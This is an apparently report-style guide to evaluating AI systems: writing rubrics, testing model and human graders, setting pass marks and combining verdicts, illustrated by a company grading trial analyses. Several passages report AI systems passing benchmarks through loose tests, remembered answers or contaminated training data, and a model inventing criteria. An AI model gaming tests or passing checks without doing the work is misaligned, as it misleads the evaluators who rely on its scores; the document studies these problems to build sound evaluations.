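The biology questions had 1 to 22 items each, so they provide the best evidence on whether to judge items separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, had an error of 26.3 per cent when it judged all the items in one call and 15.5 per cent when it judged each one in a separate call. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with separate calls, though the difference was within the margin of error. Small models may be less able than larger ones to handle a long list in one call.

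Separate calls also cost more, because with 12 checks a model grader would have to read each of the 200 reports 12 times instead of once. Dev and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a current model might handle much longer lists of checks in one call. The company could find out by grading 20 analyses both ways and comparing the results with its statisticians' grades.

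A grader's mistakes also add up when an analysis has to pass every check, as they did with the four judgements. If a grader gets each check right 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would pass 92 per cent of sound analyses with four checks and 78 per cent with 12. A check is worth adding only if it catches enough unsound work to justify the sound work it will wrongly fail.

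### Criteria written by people and by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can both write and apply a rubric, using 1,147 pairs of answers to the same instruction. For each pair, the model had to choose the answer that people had preferred, using no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or one written by people.

Each human-written rubric had 2 to 10 yes/no items. Two annotators separately wrote items after reading only the instruction, not the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Many of the answer pairs were deliberately misleading, because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This helps explain why some models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

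| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven models, the human rubric outperformed the model's own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Writing more criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached about 57 per cent however many rubrics it generated, but 75 per cent with two items from a human rubric and 85 per cent with eight.

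One instruction gave an amount of 120,000 and a period of 30 years, and asked what the savings would be. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out that the interest rate was missing. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that invented a 3 per cent rate over one that asked for the real rate. In a trial analysis, the equivalent mistake would be to reward a precise estimate that rests on an invented reason for the dropouts.

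Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' criteria were more often very rigid and more often unnecessary. Depending on the method, 54 to 76 per cent of them matched nothing in the human rubrics. The researchers call these criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because a criterion can be useful even if two annotators didn't think of it.

RubricBench tests models on choosing between two answers, using pairs selected to be difficult, so the gap might be smaller when a model scores ordinary work. But the result shows that models apply good criteria much better than they choose them, which explains why splitting a rubric can help in one study and harm in another.

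#### The cost of expert criteria

PaperBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, involves experts unusually heavily in writing its rubrics. AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and the researchers who wrote each paper helped write its rubric. The rubrics contain 8,316 separately graded requirements, or about 416 per paper. A paper's researchers know which details their results depend on, but they may also include details that reflect only how they happened to do the work.

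*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent more than 10 hours on a rubric for summarising legal cases. The rubric has 26 items and applies to 100 cases, so the time per case is small. The diabetes company can likewise use one rubric for all 200 trials. HealthBench, by contrast, needed criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations.

### Levels, weights and negative points

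Yes/no criteria suit facts, such as whether the report gives the number of dropouts. A rubric can describe several levels for qualities that vary by degree, such as how clear an explanation is. A level described as "a doctor could follow the reasoning without looking at the code" gives a grader something to check, whereas levels labelled "good" and "very good" are hard to tell apart.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric with described levels on student essays. Two experienced English tutors graded 96 essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. GPT-4.1 then scored the same essays with and without the tutors' rubric. Its total scores agreed with the tutors' at 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without it, on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

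The tutors used the rubric in both comparisons, but the model had it in only one. The result therefore shows that a rubric can bring a model's grades closer to those of people who use the same rubric, but not that the grades are better. The totals also hide some disagreement, as agreement on content was only 0.53.

In another test, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on each of 640 essays. The runs agreed almost perfectly with each other, at 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with the experts' total scores was only 0.68 on the weighted kappa. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently differ consistently from the experts even when the rubric's levels are clear.

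#### When a score should stop rising

Weights let an output's merits make up for a fault. That makes sense for an essay but not for a trial analysis. If the method were worth 3 points out of 10, an analysis that mishandled the dropouts could be misleading and still score 70 per cent. The company's four judgements all have to be right, so it shouldn't use weights to decide whether an analysis is sound.

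Pencharz and colleagues dealt with this problem by making their levels cumulative. To earn a 6, for example, a plan had to meet every requirement for levels 1 to 6. The model grader worked up the levels and stopped at the first requirement that the plan failed. A plan that scored below 5 out of 10 lacked something essential and would not work.

A drawback is that after a single early fault, the score no longer reflects the rest of the work. Two plans might both score 2 because of the same omission, although fixing it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The researchers therefore also gave partial credit, with 1 to 4 points for each requirement. The company could likewise report both how many analyses were sound and how many passed each check, so the developer could see what to fix.

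If a rubric only adds points, an output can score higher by including everything that might earn one, even if some of it is wrong. Some HealthBench criteria therefore subtract points for harmful content. This is a sensible precaution, but none of the studies in this section compared the same rubric with and without negative points. If a flaw is serious enough to make an output unusable, failing the output outright is safer than subtracting points.

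A program should combine the verdicts on each criterion into an overall judgment. Even with human rubrics, the models in RubricBench sometimes reported that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The model reported that an answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer for its better explanation. If the model returns only a verdict on each criterion, a program can apply the company's rule without exceptions.

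### Reference and sample answers

A grader with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Ruan and colleagues used reference answers in a test of 11 professional tasks, including legal summaries and clinical notes. One model extracted the parts of the output relevant to each item on an expert's checklist, and another model compared them with an extract from a human-written answer.

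The tested systems produced relevant content for more than 67 per cent of the checklist items, but much of it was wrong. The best system scored only 26.8 per cent on a measure that combines how much of the reference its output covered with how much of its output the reference supported. The systems date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do far better. But the gap shows how lenient a rubric is when it checks only whether an output mentions a subject. "Discusses side effects" is a much weaker criterion than "lists the side effects in the specialist's note, with the correct numbers".

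Ruan and colleagues found that two models agreed closely when they made the comparisons, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. This is some evidence that the choice of model matters little, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

The diabetes company can use the result its own statisticians reached when each trial ended as the reference. A grader may wrongly treat any difference from that result as an error. A sound analysis may give a slightly different estimate because it handles dropouts differently, and the original result may itself contain a mistake. The company could set a range around each original result and send any estimate outside it to a statistician.

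Sample answers help to show where the line between pass and fail lies. A grader would learn more from two analyses that differ only in how they treat dropouts, one sound and one unsound, than from an excellent analysis and a terrible one. But bad samples can make grading worse. In the RAND study, GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 11.9 to 33.3 per cent with optimised prompts that included artificial examples. The software had also changed the instructions, so the examples may not be the cause. The company should still test its samples, and shouldn't reuse them as gold items.

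### Quotations and "cannot tell"

Pencharz and colleagues found that their model grader occasionally credited a plan with information it didn't contain. Asking the grader to quote the output before each verdict makes this error easier to catch, because a program can search the output for the exact words and reject the verdict if they are missing. A person reviewing the grade can also go straight to the quoted passage.

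In Ruan and colleagues' method, the model also extracts the relevant content before anyone judges it. People and models checked the extracts from the expert answers for two of the tasks and found them over 90 per cent faithful and complete. But nobody in these studies compared grades with and without quotations. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing, so for a claim such as "the report never mentions the dropouts", the grader should list the sections it searched.

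The extraction step also let the model return "N/A" if an answer contained nothing on an item. This differs from "cannot tell", which is for cases where the grader has the information but the rubric doesn't determine the verdict, or where a file won't open. If a report doesn't mention dropouts, the grader knows the information is absent and should answer "no".

Without that option, a model has to guess, and its guess looks like any other grade. In RubricBench, when two answers met every item equally well and the rubric had no rule for ties, one model invented an extra criterion to choose between them.

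The evaluator then has to decide how to handle the uncertain cases. Suppose the grader answers "cannot tell" for 20 of the 200 analyses and passes 174 of the other 180. If the company drops the 20, the system scores 96.7 per cent and meets the threshold, but if all 20 are unsound, the true score is 87 per cent. The uncertain analyses are probably harder than average, so a person has to grade them before the company reports a score.

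### Tests that were too strict and too loose

Writing a rubric involves the same trade-off as writing requirements for graders. Vague criteria leave so much to interpretation that grades vary between graders and runs, while narrow criteria give stable grades but reject good work that nobody foresaw. Software tests are the narrowest criteria, and two large audits show how they can fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

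In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, which is the same mistake as insisting on multiple imputation. One problem concerned a program that draws diagrams of code but ignored some of the information in that code. The tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A solution that used any other name crashed before the tests could check whether it worked.

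In another 26, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One of these came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests checked all three fixes but the description mentioned only one, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

These faults survived a careful review. In 2024, three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems so that OpenAI could remove those with unfair tests. A narrow test may be easier to notice after seeing a good solution fail it, because before that the reviewer has to imagine all the ways someone might solve the problem.

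Narrow tests can also reward a system for having seen the answers. One problem required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning showed that its training had included information about when the setting appeared in the public software. OpenAI found that the model solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. Similarly, a developer who learned that the diabetes company wanted multiple imputation could train a system to use it in every trial, even where another method would be better.

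#### The replacement

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4 per cent) to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken.

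Some tests were again too strict, and others were so loose that they passed incomplete work. The engineers chose loose tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, but the agents chose them in only 4.1 per cent. Loose tests are harder to spot because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes.

The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so such a model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56. The model may have got past a loose test with an incomplete solution, or may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out, but its score alone doesn't show which.

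OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because its own models compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in calling SWE-bench Verified contaminated, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI published specific examples that others can check, and later admitted that its recommended replacement was also faulty. That makes its findings more credible, although another group might have drawn the line between strict and broken differently.

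More importantly, OpenAI's first audit looked at problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that rejected good work. METR's maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed the same benchmark's tests, so they instead found tests that accepted bad work.

### Revising criteria after seeing outputs

People rarely get a rubric right before they have used it. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). According to Bai and colleagues' summary, evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more outputs. The finding predates current models, but it probably still holds because it describes how people behave.

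Other studies found something similar. In Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues' *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), eight people who evaluate models for a living wrote criteria for news headlines. They wanted several rounds to refine the criteria, and one struggled to write any before seeing the headlines. Bai and colleagues had six people write a rubric, apply it and revise it until they were satisfied, which took about two rounds. One realised her criterion for organisation was also affecting grammar, and decided to limit it to structure.

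Such changes can improve the rubric. The diabetes company might not think of mixed models until it sees the system use one, and it would make no sense to keep failing sound analyses because the rubric didn't anticipate them. But an evaluator that can revise the rubric can also keep revising it until it gets a score it likes.

Suppose the system passes 186 of the 200 analyses, or 93 per cent. The company's managers look through the 14 failures and find three rules that seem too strict. They relax all three, which turns six failures into passes and raises the score to 96 per cent. Each change may be reasonable by itself. But nobody checked the 186 passes for rules that were too lenient, so the changes could only raise the score.

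The company can avoid most of this by revising the rubric on other work. The specialist and the senior statistician should first write their criteria without seeing any outputs. They can then try the criteria on perhaps 30 analyses of trials outside the 200, including some by a different system. They may discover mixed models and ambiguous wording this way, before anything depends on the result. They should then freeze the text and the model grader's instructions, and record the date.

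Some problems with the rubric will still appear only during the real grading. The outside adjudicator should decide on any change to the rubric without knowing the current score or how many analyses would change from invalid to valid. She should be able to justify the change in terms that apply to any analysis, such as "a mixed model is valid when readings are missing for these reasons", and not by her opinion of one report, such as "this report seems fine to me".

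Anyone checking the rubric for faults should review as many passes as failures. If the rubric changes, the graders should apply the new version to all 200 analyses, because a clearer definition may also turn some passes into failures. The company should report the score under both versions. If the system reaches 95 per cent only under the revised rubric, the company should test it on a fresh set of trials before letting anyone sign off the system's work.

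## Testing human graders before and during the work

The diabetes company's specification requires every grader to get at least 16 of 20 gold items right before starting to grade. The test takes 15 hours per person, and a statistician who has worked on trials for twenty years may wonder why her record isn't enough.

### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts give more accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in medicine, ecology and related fields, from near-novices to people with decades of experience. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on five to ten factual questions from their field. The researchers already knew the answers, for example from experiments not yet published.

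Participants' ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though some introductions lasted only about a minute. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged across the workshops from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion, and from −0.47 to 0.12 after participants had discussed the questions and answered again. A negative correlation means that highly rated people were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

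These results don't rule out a weak relationship between status and accuracy, because the workshops had only 13 to 25 people each. Nine of the twelve correlations favoured the highly rated people, and the average across the workshops was about −0.18 in both rounds, so status would explain about 3 per cent of the differences in accuracy. The participants were also estimating quantities, which is a different task from grading someone else's work.

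Other research suggests that relevant training matters more than rank. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy didn't clearly differ by title, age or employer, although those who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty better. In *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught*, undergraduates scored 59 per cent on a test of research methods and doctoral students scored 74 per cent, but postdoctoral researchers did no better than the doctoral students. Self-described non-experts whose first degree was in a methods subject scored 86 per cent, while self-described experts with a biology or psychology degree scored 83 and 79 per cent respectively.

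These results support the company's requirement for trial experience, but they give it little reason to prefer a professor to the statistician with a master's degree.

### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Experts can also be wrong about the answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones in the version released on 12 June, together 42 per cent of the original 350. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, so a reviewer who only reads the solution can easily miss a mistake.

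*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions from subject experts, each supposed to have a clear answer that is easy to verify. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI research tools, used its own AI agent and outside experts to check the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against published papers (Ríos, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). It found that the papers directly contradicted 29 per cent of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, LessWrong, 2025). It judged that roughly another 20 per cent depended on interpretation.

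One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, and chemists predict it would be a solid.

After FutureHouse published its findings, the exam's developers did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Their experts disputed 18 per cent of the answers, or 25 per cent when a single expert's dissent counted. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*.

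The original reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The selection method probably also raised the share of false answers, because it kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will seem to get almost any question wrong if the official answer is false. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with false answers, and that the models solve 90 per cent of the other 950. Only 95 good questions remain, along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of false answers rises from 5 per cent to about a third.

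The company could make the same mistake with its gold items. If it assumed that the analyses most candidates graded "wrongly" were usefully difficult, and kept them for that reason, it would collect the ones where its own grade was wrong.

### Three psychiatrists

Sometimes experts don't agree that there is a correct answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences.

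They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor. The researchers treated anything below 0.40 as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm caused some of the greatest disagreement, and replies about attention disorders caused the least.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the first said that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

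Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle rather than by mistake. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the factors about harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, yet later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The stricter psychiatrist's average of more than 4.7 on these factors could therefore mean either that the replies were almost harmless or that they were very dangerous. No psychiatrist rated a reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent each of them was.

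### Building gold items and training graders

The company needs 40 gold items, 20 for the entry test and 20 to use during the work. They should come from trials outside the 200. The easiest way to be sure of a correct grade is to take a sound analysis and plant an error, such as leaving out the patients who stopped taking the drug. But planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so some items should contain mistakes that an AI system made. Two senior statisticians should redo those analyses separately. If they still disagree after comparing their work, the company should discard the item.

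Half of the gold items should be sound. If 18 of the 20 were sound, a grader who passed everything would score 18 and qualify without catching any errors. The sound items should include unusual but valid methods, so that the test also exposes graders who fail whatever they don't recognise.

The company should also try the test on people who aren't qualified. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that if experts and novices get similar scores, either the experts aren't experts or the test is bad, and that nobody would notice this without a novice group. Five trial statisticians and five statisticians who have never worked on a trial would be enough for a rough check. If both groups average 18 out of 20, the errors are too easy to spot. If both average 11, the test is too hard or its answer key is wrong.

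Training comes before the test and uses different examples. The graders could mark four analyses alone, compare their reasons with the adjudicator's, and discuss any differences. After that they should work separately, because graders who keep discussing the analyses no longer give independent opinions.

### Setting the pass mark

A grader who is right with probability *p* on each of 20 items gets at least 16 right with this probability:

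P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the grader gets right. The formula assumes that all items are equally hard and that the grader's mistakes are independent. The table compares longer tests that keep the 80 per cent pass mark and take 45 minutes per item.

| Gold items | Needed to pass | A 70% grader passes | An 80% grader passes | A 90% grader fails | Hours per candidate |
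|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 63% | 4% | 15 |
| 40 | 32 | 11% | 59% | 2% | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 56% | 0.1% | 75 |

More items mainly help to exclude weak graders. They do very little to settle whether someone who is right 80 per cent of the time should pass, because that is exactly the pass mark. A hundred items would separate the other two kinds of grader almost perfectly, but testing ten people would take 750 hours, more than the whole grading job.

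Suppose the company tests 20 candidates, half of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent. With a 20-item test, it would admit on average 9.6 of the good graders and 2.4 of the weak ones, so a fifth of its panel would be weak. A second 20-item test during the work would leave on average 9.2 good graders and 0.6 weak ones.

The total score can hide a serious weakness. A grader could reach 16 by passing all ten sound analyses and catching only six of the ten unsound ones, even though the company cares most about catching unsound work. To prevent this, the company could require at least 8 out of 10 in each group. A 70 per cent grader would then pass only 15 per cent of the time, but a 90 per cent grader would fail 14 per cent of the time instead of 4. The stricter rule is reasonable if there are enough candidates, but not if the company can barely fill the panel.

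### Watching for problems during the work

Graders tire, become stricter or start skimming. The company should therefore mix the second set of gold items, unlabeled, with the real analyses so that graders treat them like any other work. Each grader has 40 real analyses to grade, so five gold items could go into each batch of ten.

Two mistakes in a batch of five should prompt a conversation but not a dismissal. A grader who is right 90 per cent of the time will make two or more mistakes in 8 per cent of batches, while a grader who is right 70 per cent of the time will do so in 47 per cent of them. The company should also check how long each grade takes. If grading an analysis usually takes 45 minutes and someone finishes in six, the adjudicator should read that grader's written reason carefully.

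Removal depends on the total for all 20. Even if all ten graders are right 90 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one fails the second test through bad luck, so the company should keep one or two qualified people in reserve. If the rubric changes, or a new version of the system makes different kinds of mistakes, everyone needs a new test.

### What more graders add

Three graders who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote 89.6 per cent of the time:

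0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

This is true only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that graders with the same training all get the same 10 per cent of the analyses wrong, and make enough independent mistakes on the rest that each is right 80 per cent of the time overall.

| Graders | Independent mistakes | Half of each grader's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
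| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |

Seven graders who share half their mistakes are no more accurate than three whose mistakes are independent. Adding more graders who share half their mistakes could never raise accuracy above 90 per cent. The company would probably gain more from choosing statisticians with different training than from adding people with the same background.

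Its own arrangement, two graders and an adjudicator, is also more efficient than a large panel. If the two graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on the right verdict for 64 per cent of the analyses, agree on the wrong one for 4 per cent, and disagree on the other 32 per cent. An adjudicator who judges 95 per cent of these disagreements correctly would raise the share of correct verdicts to 94.4 per cent, as good as five graders. She would read 64 of the 200 analyses, whereas three extra graders would each read all 200. But she never sees the analyses that both graders got wrong, so she should also check a random sample of the ones they agree on.

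### Giving some graders more weight

A majority vote treats every grader as equally good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different way to combine experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, known as the classical model. Burgman and colleagues based their workshops partly on his methods. In the classical model, each expert answers some questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, they give three figures that they think have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of being above the truth.

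The organiser scores the experts on calibration and informativeness. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the low figure, 45 per cent between the low and middle figures, 45 per cent between the middle and high figures, and 5 per cent above the high one. With *pᵢ* for these expected shares and *sᵢ* for the observed shares, the mismatch is:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

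For *N* questions, the organiser compares 2*N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On 20 questions, an expert whose four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers matches the expected shares exactly and scores 1. An expert with 2, 8, 7 and 3 scores about 0.27. An overconfident expert with 5 in each range, so that half the true answers fall outside the stated limits, scores about 0.0001.

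Experts who give narrower ranges score higher on informativeness, which is measured because a well-calibrated expert can still be too vague to help. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.27 were 1.5 times as informative as the one who scored 1, their weights would be 29 and 71 per cent.

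The company's graders give verdicts rather than ranges, so they would have to state the probability that each analysis is sound. A calibrated grader would be right about 80 per cent of the time when she said 80 per cent, and an informative one would often give probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. The weights make sense only if the known answers are correct and the gold items resemble the real work. Twenty items would also leave only a few at each level of probability, so luck would largely determine the weights. The company should give equal weight to everyone who passes the test. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the group's simple average after discussion was usually about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's estimate, or more accurate.

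#### Estimating error rates without gold items

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no known answers. It infers each grader's error rates from how the graders agree and disagree:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
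4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

With this method, one grader's verdict can outweigh the majority's. Suppose the method estimates that one grader is right 95 per cent of the time and two others 65 per cent, and that half of the analyses are sound. The most accurate grader fails an analysis that the other two pass. The odds that it is sound are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.65 / 0.35)², or about 0.18 to 1, so there is an 85 per cent chance the most accurate grader is right.

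But the method assumes that graders make independent mistakes, that each grader is equally accurate on easy and hard items, and that graders are better than chance overall. If eight of the company's ten graders wrongly thought that only multiple imputation was acceptable, the method would rate them as accurate and the two who were right as inaccurate. Only gold items or another outside check would reveal the problem.

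The method also needs at least three graders on some of the items. Two graders' verdicts can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the share of good items and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Rotating the company's ten graders in different pairs wouldn't solve this, because many combinations of error rates and shares of good items would still fit the results equally well. The company could use the method as a supplement by having a third person grade perhaps 50 of the analyses.

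### Carelessness and professional disagreement

When graders disagree, the company has to find out whether somebody made a mistake. One way is to give each grader a few items twice, a week or more apart. Careless graders will often contradict themselves, while a grader with a different professional standard will usually give the same grade for the same reason. The adjudicator can also point out a passage a grader may have missed. A grader who overlooked it will often change the grade immediately, but one who considered it harmless won't. Careless mistakes also tend to raise some scores and lower others, whereas the strict psychiatrist's scores for boundaries were consistently low.

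A careless grader needs more training or a reminder of how long the work should take, and somebody else should regrade the affected items. If careful graders interpret the rubric differently, it probably needs revising. Professional opinions may still differ even when everyone understands the rubric.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or an adjudicator could have resolved the psychiatrists' differences. They argue that long discussions can produce conformity, and that an adjudicator would have forced at least one psychiatrist to abandon a legitimate approach to treatment. They want experts to state their approach before they start, and evaluators to keep the ratings from different approaches separate. They also recommend that a person oversee the system in the kinds of cases where experts strongly disagree.

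This is good advice for conflicts of values, but adjudication could still help with the dispute about boundaries, which combines a question of fact with a question of policy. Psychiatrists could almost certainly agree on whether a reply tells users that they are talking to an AI. The evaluator can decide whether every reply must do so and publish that policy. Readers who prefer another policy could then recalculate the score.

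*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives some support to this approach. The researchers worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters who applied the criteria agreed substantially. The raters weren't specialists, though. Their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but a panel of psychiatrists might still have disputed them.

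The company may face a similar dispute about how cautiously an analysis must treat missing readings. Suppose 193 of the 200 analyses are sound by the more lenient standard and 184 by the stricter one. The scores are then 96.5 and 92 per cent, which fall on opposite sides of the 95 per cent threshold. Averaging them would give 94.25 per cent, a result that neither standard produces. The company should decide which standard its claim requires, preferably before it knows the scores, and report both scores.

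### Removing a grader

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can remove graders with little risk of influencing the result. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere, had developed a new way of scoring search results and wanted to know whether people would agree with it or with the standard method. They paid 46 contractors $35 an hour to grade search results. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject.

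A separate team recruited the graders and checked the quality of their work, and only this team was in contact with them. It could exclude a grader only for reasons unrelated to either scoring method, such as failing attention checks. These checks were irrelevant documents placed among the search results, and if a grader gave any of them credit, the whole review was discarded. Both scoring methods already rated these documents as irrelevant, so discarding a review for this reason couldn't favour either.

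The team removed one grader. The remaining graders agreed with the new method in 72.4 per cent of the cases where the two methods picked different result lists as better. With the removed grader's 14 reviews included, the figure was 72.3 per cent. The study isn't fully independent, because Cohere sells search tools and the researchers wrote the grading questions themselves, but readers can see from the two figures that the removal made almost no difference.

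In the same study, averaging three people's grades made them more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability rose from 0.57 for a single grader, which is below the usual standard, to 0.80 for the average.

Removing a grader for low agreement with the others, as the team permitted, is risky. It would probably have excluded the strict psychiatrist, who had a coherent reason for disagreeing. It also makes a panel look more reliable than it was, because the remaining graders agree more closely. Low agreement is a good reason to investigate a grader, but the decision to remove them should depend on their results on gold or repeated items, or on evidence of misconduct.

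The diabetes company should let the person who trains the graders apply the removal rules, without showing her the system's score or how each grader affects it. If she removes someone, another qualified grader should regrade all 40 analyses that person graded. The company should then report how many graders she removed, why, and what the score would have been with their original grades.

### Graders who secretly use a model

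A grader can also pass the test honestly and then have a chatbot do the grading. This would expose confidential material and could make the panel much less useful. If two of three graders copy their verdicts from the same model, its verdict always wins the vote, so a panel that should be right 89.6 per cent of the time would be exactly as accurate as the model. The model may also belong to the same family as the system under test and favour that system's work.

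It is hard to know how many expert graders use a language model to do their grading, since those who do have a reason to hide it. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers in a small study used a language model when paid to summarise medical abstracts. Those workers weren't experts, and the models have improved greatly since. In mathematics, experts' open use of AI has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Many graders may therefore use a model in their normal work and see little wrong with using one to grade.

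Gold items won't necessarily catch graders who have a model do their work, because a good model may score above 16. The company's rule that graders work only on its computers is a better safeguard, although a grader could still photograph the screen. Hourly pay removes much of the incentive to rush. The adjudicator can also call graders at random and ask them to explain a recent grade. Someone who spent 45 minutes on an analysis should be able to say what worried them about it. Software meant to detect AI-written text can mistake a person's plain prose for a model's, so its result alone isn't a fair reason to remove anyone.

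A complete ban may also be unnecessary. A statistician might reasonably want help with unfamiliar R code, and could get it from an approved model that runs on the company's computers and records every question. The rules should state that graders may ask what the code does but not whether the analysis is sound.

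## Testing a model before it grades

A model could grade the diabetes company's 200 analyses in an afternoon, while people would need 300 hours. But testing the model takes a lot of human work, so the company should decide whether it wants a model to grade before testing one.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends treating this decision as a separate step in the design, because the wish to automate can change what an evaluation measures. Suppose a model struggles to judge whether a report's conclusions follow from its results. The company might instead ask it whether the report discusses its limitations, which is easier to check but much less important. The evaluation would then no longer test the conclusions, even though nobody had decided to drop them. The company can avoid this by testing the model on each of its four judgements and having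 people make any that the model can't.

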